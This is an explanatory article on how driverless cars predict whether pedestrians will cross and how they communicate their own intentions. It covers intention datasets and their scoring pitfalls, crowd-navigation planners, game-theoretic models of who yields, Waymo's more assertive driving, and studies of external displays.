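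PSI defines intention more narrowly, as the intention to cross in front of a particular car, at a particular place, before the car gets there, which is closer to what a driverless car needs to predict. The raters were 74 licensed American drivers aged 19 to 77, and between 9 and 24 of them rated each video. They went through each video frame by frame, choosing "cross", "not cross" or "not sure", and wrote down their reasons whenever they changed their answer.

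In more than 30% of the encounters, there was a moment when fewer than half the raters agreed on any one answer. It is unclear what a correct prediction would be at such a moment. Jing and colleagues kept all the answers instead of only the most popular one, and their model did slightly better when its training took the disagreement into account.

Frame-by-frame judgements can also show whether people can infer an intention before the pedestrian acts on it. To test this, a 2025 analysis of 111 cases from PSI averaged the answers of 24 raters, counting "cross" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "not cross" as 0. It treated an intention to cross as clear once the average passed 0.67. If 10 raters chose "cross", 10 "not sure" and 4 "not cross", the average would be 0.625, just below the threshold.

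When pedestrians were already walking and went on to cross, raters became sure of their intention an average of 1.01 seconds before the action (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.95 seconds). For walkers who sped up to cross, the average lead was 0.98 seconds. Either lead would give a car useful extra time to brake. In the other three groups, including people who slowed down and did not cross, raters on average became sure only after the movement had begun. But the evidence is thin, because the timing differences between the five groups were not statistically significant and very few pedestrians went from standing still to walking.

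### Recent scores

*SafeCrossNet* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy on PIE and 90% on JAAD. These figures need to be compared with a simple baseline, such as a program that gives every pedestrian whichever answer is more common in the dataset. The table shows accuracy, with F1 in brackets where available.

| System | PIE | JAAD-all | JAAD-beh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi (updated model) | 93% (0.87) | 89% (0.73) | – |
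| Li and colleagues | 90% (0.82) | 93% (0.84) | 74% (0.80) |
| *ACIT* | – | 89% | 70% (0.79) |
| Same answer for everyone | 72% | 81–82% | 62–72% |

The baselines for JAAD are ranges because researchers count its pedestrians differently. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) count 402 crossers among the 648 pedestrians in JAAD-beh, or 62%.

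On PIE, the best system makes about a quarter as many errors as the baseline. On JAAD-beh, where nearly everybody is at least thinking about crossing, the systems are not much more accurate than a program that always predicts a crossing. A JAAD score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the dataset was used. For example, SafeCrossNet's 90% would be ordinary on JAAD-all but exceptionally high on JAAD-beh.

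Accuracy also depends on the inputs. Li and colleagues gave their model labels that people had attached to the video, rather than the raw video itself. These labels recorded details such as whether the pedestrian was looking at the car or making a gesture, and whether there was a marked crossing. A driverless car would have to work all of that out for itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

The same objection applies more strongly to the highest score on PSI. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.90 on PSI 1.0, which has 110 videos, against 0.80 for the best earlier system in its comparison. Some of the model's inputs come from explanations written by the raters, which a car on the road would not have. When the researchers removed the group of inputs that includes facts about the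 surrounding traffic and a numerical encoding of text, F1 fell to 0.75. The full model scored 0.78 on PSI 2.0, which has 204 videos and is more varied.

Scores also fall as the forecast gets longer. The combined system that Vinkestijn and You tested on PIE had an F1 score of 0.78 one second ahead, 0.73 at three seconds and 0.66 at four. An earlier system's published scores dropped from 0.84 at one second to 0.61 at four. The familiar figures of around 90% are for forecasts one to two seconds ahead, which may leave a car too little time to stop.

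### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car passes 1,000 people near a kerb, and 50 of them are about to cross. Its predictor correctly classifies 90% of the crossers and 90% of everyone else.

- Of the 50 crossers, it flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 others, it wrongly flags 95.
- That makes 140 alarms, of which 45, or 32%, are correct.

So a predictor with 90% accuracy can be wrong in two out of three alarms. This happens when the *base rate*, the share of people who cross, is low. Here non-crossers outnumber crossers by 19 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among non-crossers produces more false alarms than there are crossers. If 280 of the 1,000 people were crossers, as in PIE, the same predictor would flag 252 of them and 72 non-crossers, and 78% of its alarms would be correct.

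Real systems are close to this example. On the JAAD-all dataset, Landry and Akhloufi's model identified 82% of the people who crossed, and 65% of the people it flagged did cross. Given how many people cross in that dataset, it must have wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of those who didn't. With the same error rates on a street where 5% of people cross, only about 30% of the people it flagged would cross.

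A useless predictor can even have high accuracy. In the example, a program that never predicted a crossing would be right 95% of the time and would miss all 50 people who stepped out. Vinkestijn and You found something similar when they retrained an existing system to predict further ahead. At four seconds, it scored 70% on JAAD while predicting almost no crossings, because 66% of the test cases were non-crossers.

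Two systems with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how often they miss people who are about to cross, the error that matters most to those people. On JAAD-all, Rahman and colleagues' model was right 91% of the time and Li and colleagues' model 93%. But the first missed 22% of the people who crossed, while the second missed only 1%, perhaps because it received ready-made labels. When the models predicted that someone would cross, they were right about equally often, 74% and 73% of the time.

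### Moving to other streets

Researchers usually train and test a model on different videos from the same collection. In 2022, Gesnouin and colleagues set eleven predictors a harder test by training them on one collection and testing them on another. All of them did markedly worse when moved between the PIE and JAAD collections, and some did worse than random guesses weighted by the proportion of pedestrians who crossed. General video classifiers did about as well as programs designed for pedestrians, although they had done worse when trained and tested on the same collection.

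The models' probabilities were also unreliable. If a model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. Gesnouin and colleagues averaged three versions of each model, one trained on each collection, and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. Two of the models had almost the same F1 on JAAD-all (0.37 and 0.35), but the average gap was 4 percentage points for one and 19 for the other. A planner that relied on probabilities from the model with the 19-point gap would brake too hard for some people and too gently for others.

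Newer models still have trouble. Landry and Akhloufi trained theirs on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't record numerically. Its F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on JAAD-all. The missing speed explains part of the drop, since removing it alone lowered the scores to 0.81 and 0.71. The rest is more surprising, because the model had more clips to learn from, including clips from both collections it was tested on. Landry and Akhloufi suspect overfitting, which means learning the quirks of one collection instead of patterns that hold elsewhere.

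Vinkestijn and You trained several systems only on the Toronto data and then tested them on JAAD. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three earlier predictors scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on the Toronto data at three and four seconds ahead, but between 0.44 and 0.56 on JAAD.

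The vision-language model that Vinkestijn and You retrained held up somewhat better, falling from 0.78 to 0.63 at four seconds, where the best rival scored 0.56. But JAAD has only 59 usable test cases at four seconds, about 20 of them people who crossed, so a handful of people could account for the model's lead.

A company that trains on footage from the cities it serves may avoid much of this loss. It would still have to recheck its predictor before opening in a new city, where the streets look different and people may cross differently.

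### Which pedestrians?

An overall score can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians in a test are children, and a model correctly infers the intentions of 95% of the adults but only 60% of the children. Its overall accuracy would be 93%, equal to the highest figure in the table above.

JAAD and PIE both record age group and gender, so researchers can calculate separate scores for children, but Landry and Akhloufi's comparison of 16 predictors gives one set of figures for everyone in each dataset. Small samples can also make separate scores unreliable. If children made up 5% of the 59 JAAD cases at four seconds, there would be three, and a single mistake would change their score by 33 percentage points.

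Comparing people by skin colour or wheelchair use would take more work, because Kotseruba and colleagues list neither among JAAD's labels. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that PIE has no labels for appearance. PIE also contains only daytime footage, so it cannot show differences that appear after dark, such as a camera detecting darker skin less well in poor light.

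The following observations are reasons to look for such differences, but they do not measure them. A child fills less of the picture than an adult at the same distance, and Gesnouin and colleagues found that the collections differ in pedestrian size, among other things. Li and colleagues' model classifies each pedestrian's movement as standing or walking, but a wheelchair user does neither. A wheelchair user also doesn't lift a foot before setting off, so a predictor that relies on leg joints loses one of its earliest signs of movement.

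Crossing tests also don't measure whether the car detects pedestrians in the first place. They supply a rectangle around each pedestrian, so people the car's own software would have missed don't lower the score. Suppose that software detects 98% of adults in time but only 80% of children, and the predictor then identifies 90% of the detected crossers in each group. The car would anticipate about 88% of the adults who cross and 72% of the children, but the test would show 90% for both.

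Labels that come from raters can also put a group at a disadvantage if the raters misread its behavior. For example, a blind man may turn his head away from the road to listen for traffic. If the raters take this to mean that he isn't interested in crossing, their mistake becomes the label, and a model that repeats it is scored as correct.

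## What changes when the pedestrian is also predicting the car?

A woman at the kerb who sees a driverless taxi coming decides whether to cross partly by guessing whether it will stop. What she does therefore depends on what the car does next, which its planner has not yet determined. In a recorded video, the pedestrian has already crossed or stayed put, so a prediction cannot change the outcome.

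Suppose a pedestrian will cross with probability 0.9 if the car brakes and 0.1 if it keeps its speed. A predictor that gives a single figure, say 0.5, is wrong in both cases. The car can also make its own prediction come true. If it predicts that she will cross, it brakes, she takes the braking as an invitation, and the prediction looks right. If it predicts that she will wait, it keeps its speed, she waits, and that prediction looks right too. The car could therefore have an excellent prediction record even if it had inferred very little about what she wanted.

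*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) calls the conventional design "predict then plan". The system predicts what the other person will do and holds that prediction fixed while it chooses its own movements. This saves computing time but leaves out the person's reaction to those movements, which can bring a robot to a halt in a dense crowd.

### The freezing robot problem

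Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure, the *freezing robot problem*, in 2010, and Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) covers it in detail. His small robots moved among pedestrians, but a car turning across a busy crossing faces the same problem. The problem arises in four steps.

1. The robot forecasts each person's path separately. The further ahead it looks, the less certain it is, so each forecast spreads out from a point into a wide patch of floor.
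2. In a crowd, the patches overlap. Every way forward has some risk of collision, so the robot stops or takes a long detour.
3. Better forecasts seem to be the answer, because they shrink the patches. Suppose, then, that the robot knows exactly where everybody will walk.
4. Two people come towards it shoulder to shoulder. The perfect forecast contains no gap between them, so the robot still has to stop or go round, even if the two would gladly have moved apart to let it through.

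The mathematics makes the mistake easier to see. Let r be the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ the paths of n people, and z everything the robot has observed. The robot looks for the r with the lowest expected cost:

J(r) = average of c(r, f₁, …, fₙ), with the people's paths weighted by p(f₁, …, fₙ | z)

The cost c adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. The robot's path r appears in the cost but not in the probabilities, so in this model the robot's path has no effect on anyone else's. With perfect forecasts, the averaging disappears and J(r) is the cost of r given the paths people will take. Each extra person fills more of the floor, which raises the cost of even the best r, and uncertainty raises it further. Trautman concludes that any planner built this way will freeze if the crowd is dense enough.

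People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, as if the robot were one more walker:

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

The terms after ψ (psi) are the same separate forecasts as before. ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two walkers get too close. For each pair at each moment, it includes a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h is roughly the closest that people normally come to each other, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. This makes collisions very improbable in the forecast but keeps combinations in which two people part slightly and the robot passes between them. The robot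 finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, then observes again and repeats the calculation.

A simpler approach is to pick a path for the robot and predict how people will react to it. Trautman and Patel argue in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that a model in which everyone gives way assumes that the robot can control the crowd. They expect such a model to produce "an obnoxious robot", and possibly a dangerous one. The joint model doesn't assume cooperation. If somebody keeps walking straight ahead, it treats that as evidence that they won't make room, and the robot goes round them.

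Trautman first tested the method on overhead video of a crowded doorway in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the planner had to travel between the same two points as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, against 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation. That planner tended to swing wide, yet in two scenes it still came within 11 pixels of somebody, less than the width of a person's shoulders. But the people in the video had made room for a human and could not react to a robot, so the test showed only that the cooperative planner could anticipate the gap.

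Trautman tested a robot in the lunchtime crowd at a Caltech dining hall. Caltech's *Prepare Ye Way Droid* says that once a robot enters a crowd, "the observer becomes the observed". A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. Trautman and Patel report that 80 of 126 runs (63%) were unsafe with the planner that expected no cooperation, compared with 21 of 108 (19%) with the best cooperative planner.

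Those totals overstate the cooperative planner's safety because more of its runs were in thin crowds. If it had faced the same mix of crowds as the planner it was compared with, and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half that planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed.

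### Planning around a reaction

Drivers also rely on other people to make room. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car that nudges towards the next lane so that the cars there slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that can do this deliberately. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

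- The car's problem is to choose the actions u_R that maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H*).
- The human's problem, given u_R, is to choose the actions u_H that maximise R_H(x, u_R, u_H). The solution is u_H*.

Here x is the current situation on the road, and R_R and R_H measure how good an outcome is for the car and for the human. This is a *nested optimisation* because the car has to solve the human's optimisation problem every time it evaluates one of its own plans.

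The experiments involved other drivers, but the same reasoning would apply to a pedestrian at the kerb. If the taxi brakes, the model predicts that the woman will cross, and the taxi loses four seconds. The model also predicts that she will wait if the taxi keeps its speed, which it can do without losing any time, so a planner that minimises only the taxi's own delay keeps its speed.

The researchers learned R_H from recordings of people driving in a simulator, much as Ziebart and colleagues had learned pedestrians' preferences from the paths they walked. They also had to deal with an endless regress, since the human may be predicting the car, which is predicting the human. They avoided this by treating the encounter as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. The car leads, and the human sees what it is doing and chooses the best response.

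Even this is slow to compute. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018), each car accounts for its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. That may be adequate for a lane change, but it is much less suitable for a crossing with a dozen people, several of whom are watching each other.

The planner produced behaviors that nobody had programmed. It merged behind the human driver when it treated them as a moving obstacle, but when it could predict the driver's reaction, it merged in front on the prediction that they would brake. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other car would go first. In a follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inched forward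 at an intersection to test whether the other driver would let it through. Such probing revealed more about a driver's style or attention than passive observation did.

In both papers, studies with human participants supported the claim that the car could change what people did. But the plan to merge in front depends on the other driver noticing the car and braking. If she is looking at her phone, she may not make the "best response" that the model assumes, and a pedestrian in the same position has no vehicle to protect them. Probing is safer if the car does it early and slowly enough to back out.

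### When does influence become manipulation?

Engineers in this field use the word "manipulate" freely. Lazar and colleagues write that maximising the car's reward can implicitly manipulate the human driver, and *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) says that influential robots improve their own performance "while manipulating the human's behavior". They seem to mean little more than causing a change, though some of their examples would also count as manipulation in the everyday sense.

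A car that reverses a little at a junction accurately signals to the other driver that it is letting her go. Lazar and colleagues also describe a car that slows down in front of a human driver, expecting the driver to get impatient and change lanes. That driver would presumably be annoyed to learn why the car slowed down. So one test is whether the behaviour would still work if the person knew the reason for it. This test does not catch coercion, though. Cutting in front of someone works even when they know what the car is doing, because their only alternative is a crash, so being open about it does not remove the objection.

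The purpose matters too. Lazar and colleagues want driverless cars to form tightly spaced groups so that more vehicles fit on the road, which would also benefit human drivers. But they prove that on a three-lane road, putting the cars in the ideal order adds at most 20% to the capacity available from assigning them to the best lanes.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, trace the problem to what the car is told to optimise. A selfish planner did little harm while it treated people as obstacles, because it kept out of their way. Once it could exploit their reactions, it began to cut them off. Their remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

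total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in an alternative situation)

λ (lambda) sets how much courtesy counts. In simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, and a courteous car let an oncoming driver pass before it turned left.

Whether the taxi yields depends on the situation we use to measure the woman's loss. Suppose she loses six seconds by waiting, while the taxi still loses four by braking. Compared with an empty street, a taxi that keeps its speed delays her by six seconds, so it brakes if λ is above two-thirds. But compared with a taxi that carries on as before, it causes her no loss, because she would have had to wait anyway, so it goes first however high λ is. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when a human driver was turning right in front of a driverless car. The car went first if the comparison was with carrying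 on, and yielded if the comparison was with an absent or fully helpful car. We therefore can't use the formula alone to decide who has priority, because the result depends largely on which comparison we choose.

A car's influence on people may also wear off. According to *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), a robot car that merges in front of speeding drivers may affect them only the first few times, because people adapt to a robot that always does the same thing. The paper proposes that the robot vary its behaviour so that people find it harder to predict. That looks like a bad idea near a crossing, where a pedestrian's safety depends on knowing whether the car will stop.

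### Crossing as a game of chicken

People who have learned how a car behaves can also use that knowledge to get their way. In the game of *chicken*, two players are on course to collide, and each wants the other to give way. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) applies this game to a driverless car that meets another vehicle at an unsigned intersection or a pedestrian where there is no marked crossing. The two sides in the paper's model negotiate through a series of moves, but a version with a single move is enough to show the difficulty.

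Suppose that waiting costs the woman 1 and being hit costs her 100.

| Her choice | Cost if the car yields | Cost if the car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 100 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

Let p be how sure she is that the car will yield. Crossing carries an average loss of 100 × (1 − p) and waiting always carries a loss of 1, so she should cross only if p is above 0.99. If she is 95% sure, the average loss from crossing is 5 and she should wait, but at 99.5% it is 0.5 and she should cross.

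How certain a pedestrian must be before crossing depends on how much worse being hit is than waiting. If she is late for a train and being hit is 20 times as bad as waiting, 95% certainty is enough. If it is 10,000 times as bad, which seems nearer the truth, she needs 99.99%. Researchers have to estimate how real people weigh the two by watching them, for instance by having pairs of volunteers negotiate for priority in a plus-shaped maze, although bumping into someone in a laboratory is hardly comparable to being hit by a car.

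Now suppose everyone knows the car always yields. Then p is 1, so she loses nothing by crossing and still loses 1 by waiting. She should cross every time, and so should the man behind her. On a busy street, the taxi could sit there for as long as people kept coming.

In principle, the car could fix this by refusing to yield in only slightly more than 1% of encounters. With these losses, that would make it sensible for the woman to wait. But the refusals would have to be real, and some people would misjudge them. If the car faces the same two losses as the woman, there is an equilibrium (a point at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone) in which each goes ahead 1% of the time, so both go in one encounter out of 10,000. A fleet that met a million pedestrians a week in this way would hit a hundred of them.

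No company could defend that policy. The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always waits, so they never collide. Right-of-way rules help select one of them. But if the car must brake for anyone who ignores the rule, a pedestrian can ignore it at little risk.

### Will people take advantage of cautious cars?

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, predicts that pedestrians will take advantage of driverless cars' caution. In his model, a pedestrian at a crossing gives way to an ordinary car because the driver might be drunk or distracted, but crosses in front of a driverless car because it will be neither and will obey the law. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he writes that a good way to win at chicken is "to behave as a sociopath", which driverless cars cannot do. Pedestrians may only have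 to step into the street to make the car slow down, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane.

He doesn't regard this as entirely bad. According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, where he worked at the time, he concludes from the model that city neighbourhoods might be designed around people on foot, and that driverless cars might catch on more slowly because pedestrians keep holding them up.

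As Millard-Ball acknowledges, the argument holds only if the car has enough distance to stop. At 30 mph, even hard braking (7 metres per second squared) takes about 13 metres, not counting reaction time, so even a law-abiding car will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. At 17 mph the same braking takes about 4 metres. Pedestrians could therefore realistically exploit driverless cars on slow city streets, but trying it on fast roads would be close to suicidal.

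The model also assumes that people know which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out this weakness, citing Millard-Ball's own paper. If human drivers yield 90% of the time and driverless cars always do, driverless cars must make up over 90% of the traffic before a pedestrian who can't tell them apart can be more than 99% sure that the next car will yield. This uncertainty should restrain people for a long time if driverless cars look ordinary. It helps Waymo less, because its taxis carry conspicuous sensors.

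Fear of malfunction can deter even pedestrians who recognise the car as driverless. If the woman must be 99% sure the car will stop before she crosses, a 2% suspicion that the software has not detected her is enough to keep her on the kerb. The suspicion is reasonable, since the Waymo in Santa Monica braked for the child and still hit her. But it should fade in someone who has seen driverless cars stop many times.

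The game leaves out courtesy. If the woman would feel rude making a passenger wait, and that feeling lowers her payoff from crossing by 0.5, she needs 99.5% certainty to cross instead of 99%. If it lowers her payoff by more than 1, she waits even when she is certain that the car would stop. Results from the Caltech dining hall offer some evidence that people extend this sort of courtesy to machines. Diners had much less to fear from the robot than a pedestrian has from a car, and they could have refused to move aside. Yet the planner that counted on them to make room did far better than the one that did not. They may just have been keeping out of the way of an odd machine, though, and making room for someone walking past is a smaller concession than giving up a turn to cross.

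Habit also keeps people from exploiting driverless cars, at least for now. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* compares Romans, who cross calmly among the scooters, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash. The Romans have learned how local drivers behave. Residents of a city with thousands of driverless taxis will learn how those behave too, so habit is likely to delay exploitation more than prevent it.

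Direct evidence about pedestrians who deliberately step out in front of driverless cars is limited. Millard-Ball had not tried it when UC Santa Cruz profiled him in *Driving Change*, and said that he always saw the cars "a bit too late". The best indication that excessive caution causes problems is Waymo's response to it.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, who is quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. The article's opening, reproduced on the blog Eschaton (2025), describes how Waymos used to let the other car go first at stop signs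 and make room for drivers trying to get round a left-turning vehicle.

This supports the general point that a car which always defers will struggle in heavy traffic. It supports Millard-Ball's argument less strongly, because the examples of politeness concern other drivers, and a hesitant car can hold up traffic even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ludwick's explanation, as reported, does not mention pedestrians stepping out to stop the cars.

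Pedestrians have still noticed the change. One man told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo took him "off guard" by accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front at a crosswalk. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive partly to make them more predictable, which is plausible if people expect cars to behave as human drivers do. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, thinks it bizarre that a company with such a good safety record would risk its reputation this way.

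In the terms of the game, the car in the man's story still yielded. It saved a second or two after he had passed, but he crossed first, and he has no reason to wait next time if he believes that Waymos will keep stopping. But creeping forward while someone is still in the road may make people less sure that the car will stay put. Near the threshold, a small loss of confidence can change the decision, since a pedestrian should cross if she is 99.5% sure that the car will yield but wait if she is only 98.5% sure. Waymo could therefore discourage people from stepping out even if its cars always stopped. The same doubt would also affect slow walkers who have every right to cross, and they may wait at the kerb for a car that would have let them go.

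## How can a machine show a bystander what it will do?

The woman at the kerb is trying to work out whether the taxi will stop. The car can show her by moving in a way that makes its plan easy to recognise, which is an *implicit signal*, or by using an *external display* of lights, symbols or text for people outside the vehicle. Research papers call this display an external human-machine interface (eHMI). The usual argument for displays is that a driverless car has no driver to nod or wave her across. The strength of that argument depends on how often human drivers do this.

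### How people communicate in traffic now

Drivers and pedestrians seem to use explicit signals, such as hand gestures, very rarely. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, stationed observers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where people cross without traffic lights. The observers recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle. No driver honked, two flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured, but 89% looked towards the approaching traffic.

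The researchers also questioned some of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people said they relied much more on the vehicle's behaviour, such as its speed and distance, than on anything the driver did, and about half had used no information from the driver. Only 27% reported using eye contact to signal that they meant to cross. The observers had hoped to record eye contact, but gave up after a pilot because they could not tell when it had happened.

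Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, reached a similar conclusion from video of busy traffic, where people had to negotiate to get through. Explicit communication was "rare to non-existent", eye contact did not play a major role, and pedestrians relied more on how vehicles moved.

Gestures may still be useful despite both results. Lee and colleagues chose sites with speed limits of around 50 km/h (31 mph), and they expect more gesturing on slower roads and in deadlocks, when two people are each waiting for the other to go. Waves may be rare because people need them only when the vehicle's motion doesn't make clear who will go first. A driverless car could most need a substitute for the wave in those few encounters.

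### Cars with a hidden driver

*Ghost Driver*, a Stanford University study by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), tested how bystanders react when a car seems to have no driver. A researcher dressed as a car seat drove a Volkswagen, looking out through sheer black fabric and steering with the bottom of the wheel. The team added roof sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", but no display. Cameras recorded 67 people who met the car, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 who gave interviews, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

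Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and then briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. One participant waited, set off, and stopped again when the car seemed to move. People in these encounters had managed without a driver until the car's motion became confusing, and then they slowed down and searched the car for one.

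The experiment also suggests that some eye contact serves no purpose with a driverless car. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. A stare may shame a driver into obeying the law, but it has no such effect on software, so in the researchers' words we need not give robots "the look". Pedestrians may still want a sign that the car has detected them.

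Moore and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same disguise in ordinary traffic. According to the companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), every pedestrian crossed in front of the car with little hesitation, although its only signal was the motion of stopping. The car surprised a few of them, but most paid little attention to its apparent lack of a driver.

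This is good evidence that pedestrians don't need to see a driver when a car plainly stops for them. It is weaker evidence about real driverless cars, because a human still decided when to brake. The pedestrians were used to how humans drive, and software may slow down at different moments or for different reasons.

### Legible motion

If pedestrians rely mostly on motion, a car should move in ways that are easy to interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and as *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A robot that plans legible motion is reversing inverse planning, since it chooses its movements by calculating what an observer would infer from them.

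The two properties can conflict. If a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups close together, the straight path is efficient, and anyone who knew the target would expect it. But for most of that path, the arm could just as easily be heading for the right-hand cup. Swinging out to the left first makes the path longer and a little odd, but it lets an observer rule out the right-hand cup almost at once.

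A simplified version of their measure, with separate moments in place of continuous time, is:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(G | motion up to t) / Σ f(t)

G is the robot's true goal, and P is the probability that an observer assigns to G after watching the motion up to time t. Σ means a sum over all moments. The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments, so a robot scores well only if the observer identifies its goal early. Predictability instead depends on how efficient the motion is, assuming that people expect a robot to take an efficient route to its goal.

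For the taxi, G stands for stopping for the woman. The table compares a car that brakes early with one that brakes late, using invented beliefs.

| Seconds elapsed | Weight | Her belief that the car will stop, if it brakes early | Her belief, if it brakes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.84** | **0.58** |

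The bystander ends up equally sure that the car will stop whether it brakes early or late, but she stays unsure for longer when it brakes late. At first she even becomes less confident that it will stop, because a car still at full speed looks increasingly like one that won't.

A taxi travelling at 17 mph might have 25 metres in which to stop. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs only the last 7 metres, so for the first 2.3 seconds it moves exactly like a car that isn't going to yield. If it brakes evenly over the whole 25 metres, it starts to slow down at once, but gently, losing 2.6 mph in the first second. It could exaggerate, as the robot arm does, by losing 4.5 mph in the first second and then easing off. That would make the change easier to notice, but stopping would take about a second longer than with even braking, and the manoeuvre might annoy the passenger and the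 driver behind.

Early braking can also save time, since a pedestrian who feels confident sooner may finish crossing before the car has to stop. Lee and colleagues found that where vehicles had priority, drivers slowed for pedestrians more often than they stopped, and concluded that a driverless car could acceptably do the same.

However, braking does not show *why* a car is slowing. At the Leeds intersection, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic and 30% slowed for the pedestrian under observation. A pedestrian who took every slowing car as an offer to let them cross would often have been wrong. This is a better argument for displays than the missing wave, because motion alone often can't convey a car's reason for slowing.

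### Lights, symbols and text

Designers have proposed strips of light that show whether a car is stopping or starting, crossings that the car projects onto the road, and faces that smile at pedestrians. Whatever the format, they have to choose between a message about the car, such as "I am stopping", and an instruction, such as "You may cross".

*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that most researchers favour the message about the car. Britain's Highway Code likewise tells drivers not to wave, flash their lights or sound the horn to invite people onto a zebra crossing. A driver can say what their own vehicle will do, but not what a motorcycle overtaking it will do. The same is true of a driverless car, even one whose sensors have a good view of the motorcycle, because it does not control the motorcyclist.

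An instruction causes more trouble when several people can see it. If the taxi displays "You may cross" for the woman, a man on the opposite kerb may think it is meant for him, although he has to cross a lane where another car is approaching. "I am stopping" is true for both of them, but it doesn't show whether the other lane is clear, and a bright message can draw their eyes away from the traffic there. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to investigate how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on multi-lane streets.

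People inside the car can also confuse pedestrians. Colley, Mend and colleagues point out in *User Gesticulation With eHMIs on AVs causes Pedestrian Confusion* that a passenger may wave while playing a virtual-reality game or nod while on the phone with a friend. A pedestrian who isn't used to driverless cars could mistake either gesture for a driver's signal, and it might contradict the car's display.

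Lights without words are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants rated the same signal, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as best for conveying "I am giving way" and also as best for conveying "I will start moving". A pedestrian who confused the two messages could be badly hurt.

Large and colleagues tested three displays on a real car at the University of Nottingham, again with a driver disguised as a seat. A second researcher sat in the back, appearing to be a passenger, and changed the messages by hand. The car gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. Cameras recorded 520 pedestrians, and 64 people completed a survey about the display they had seen.

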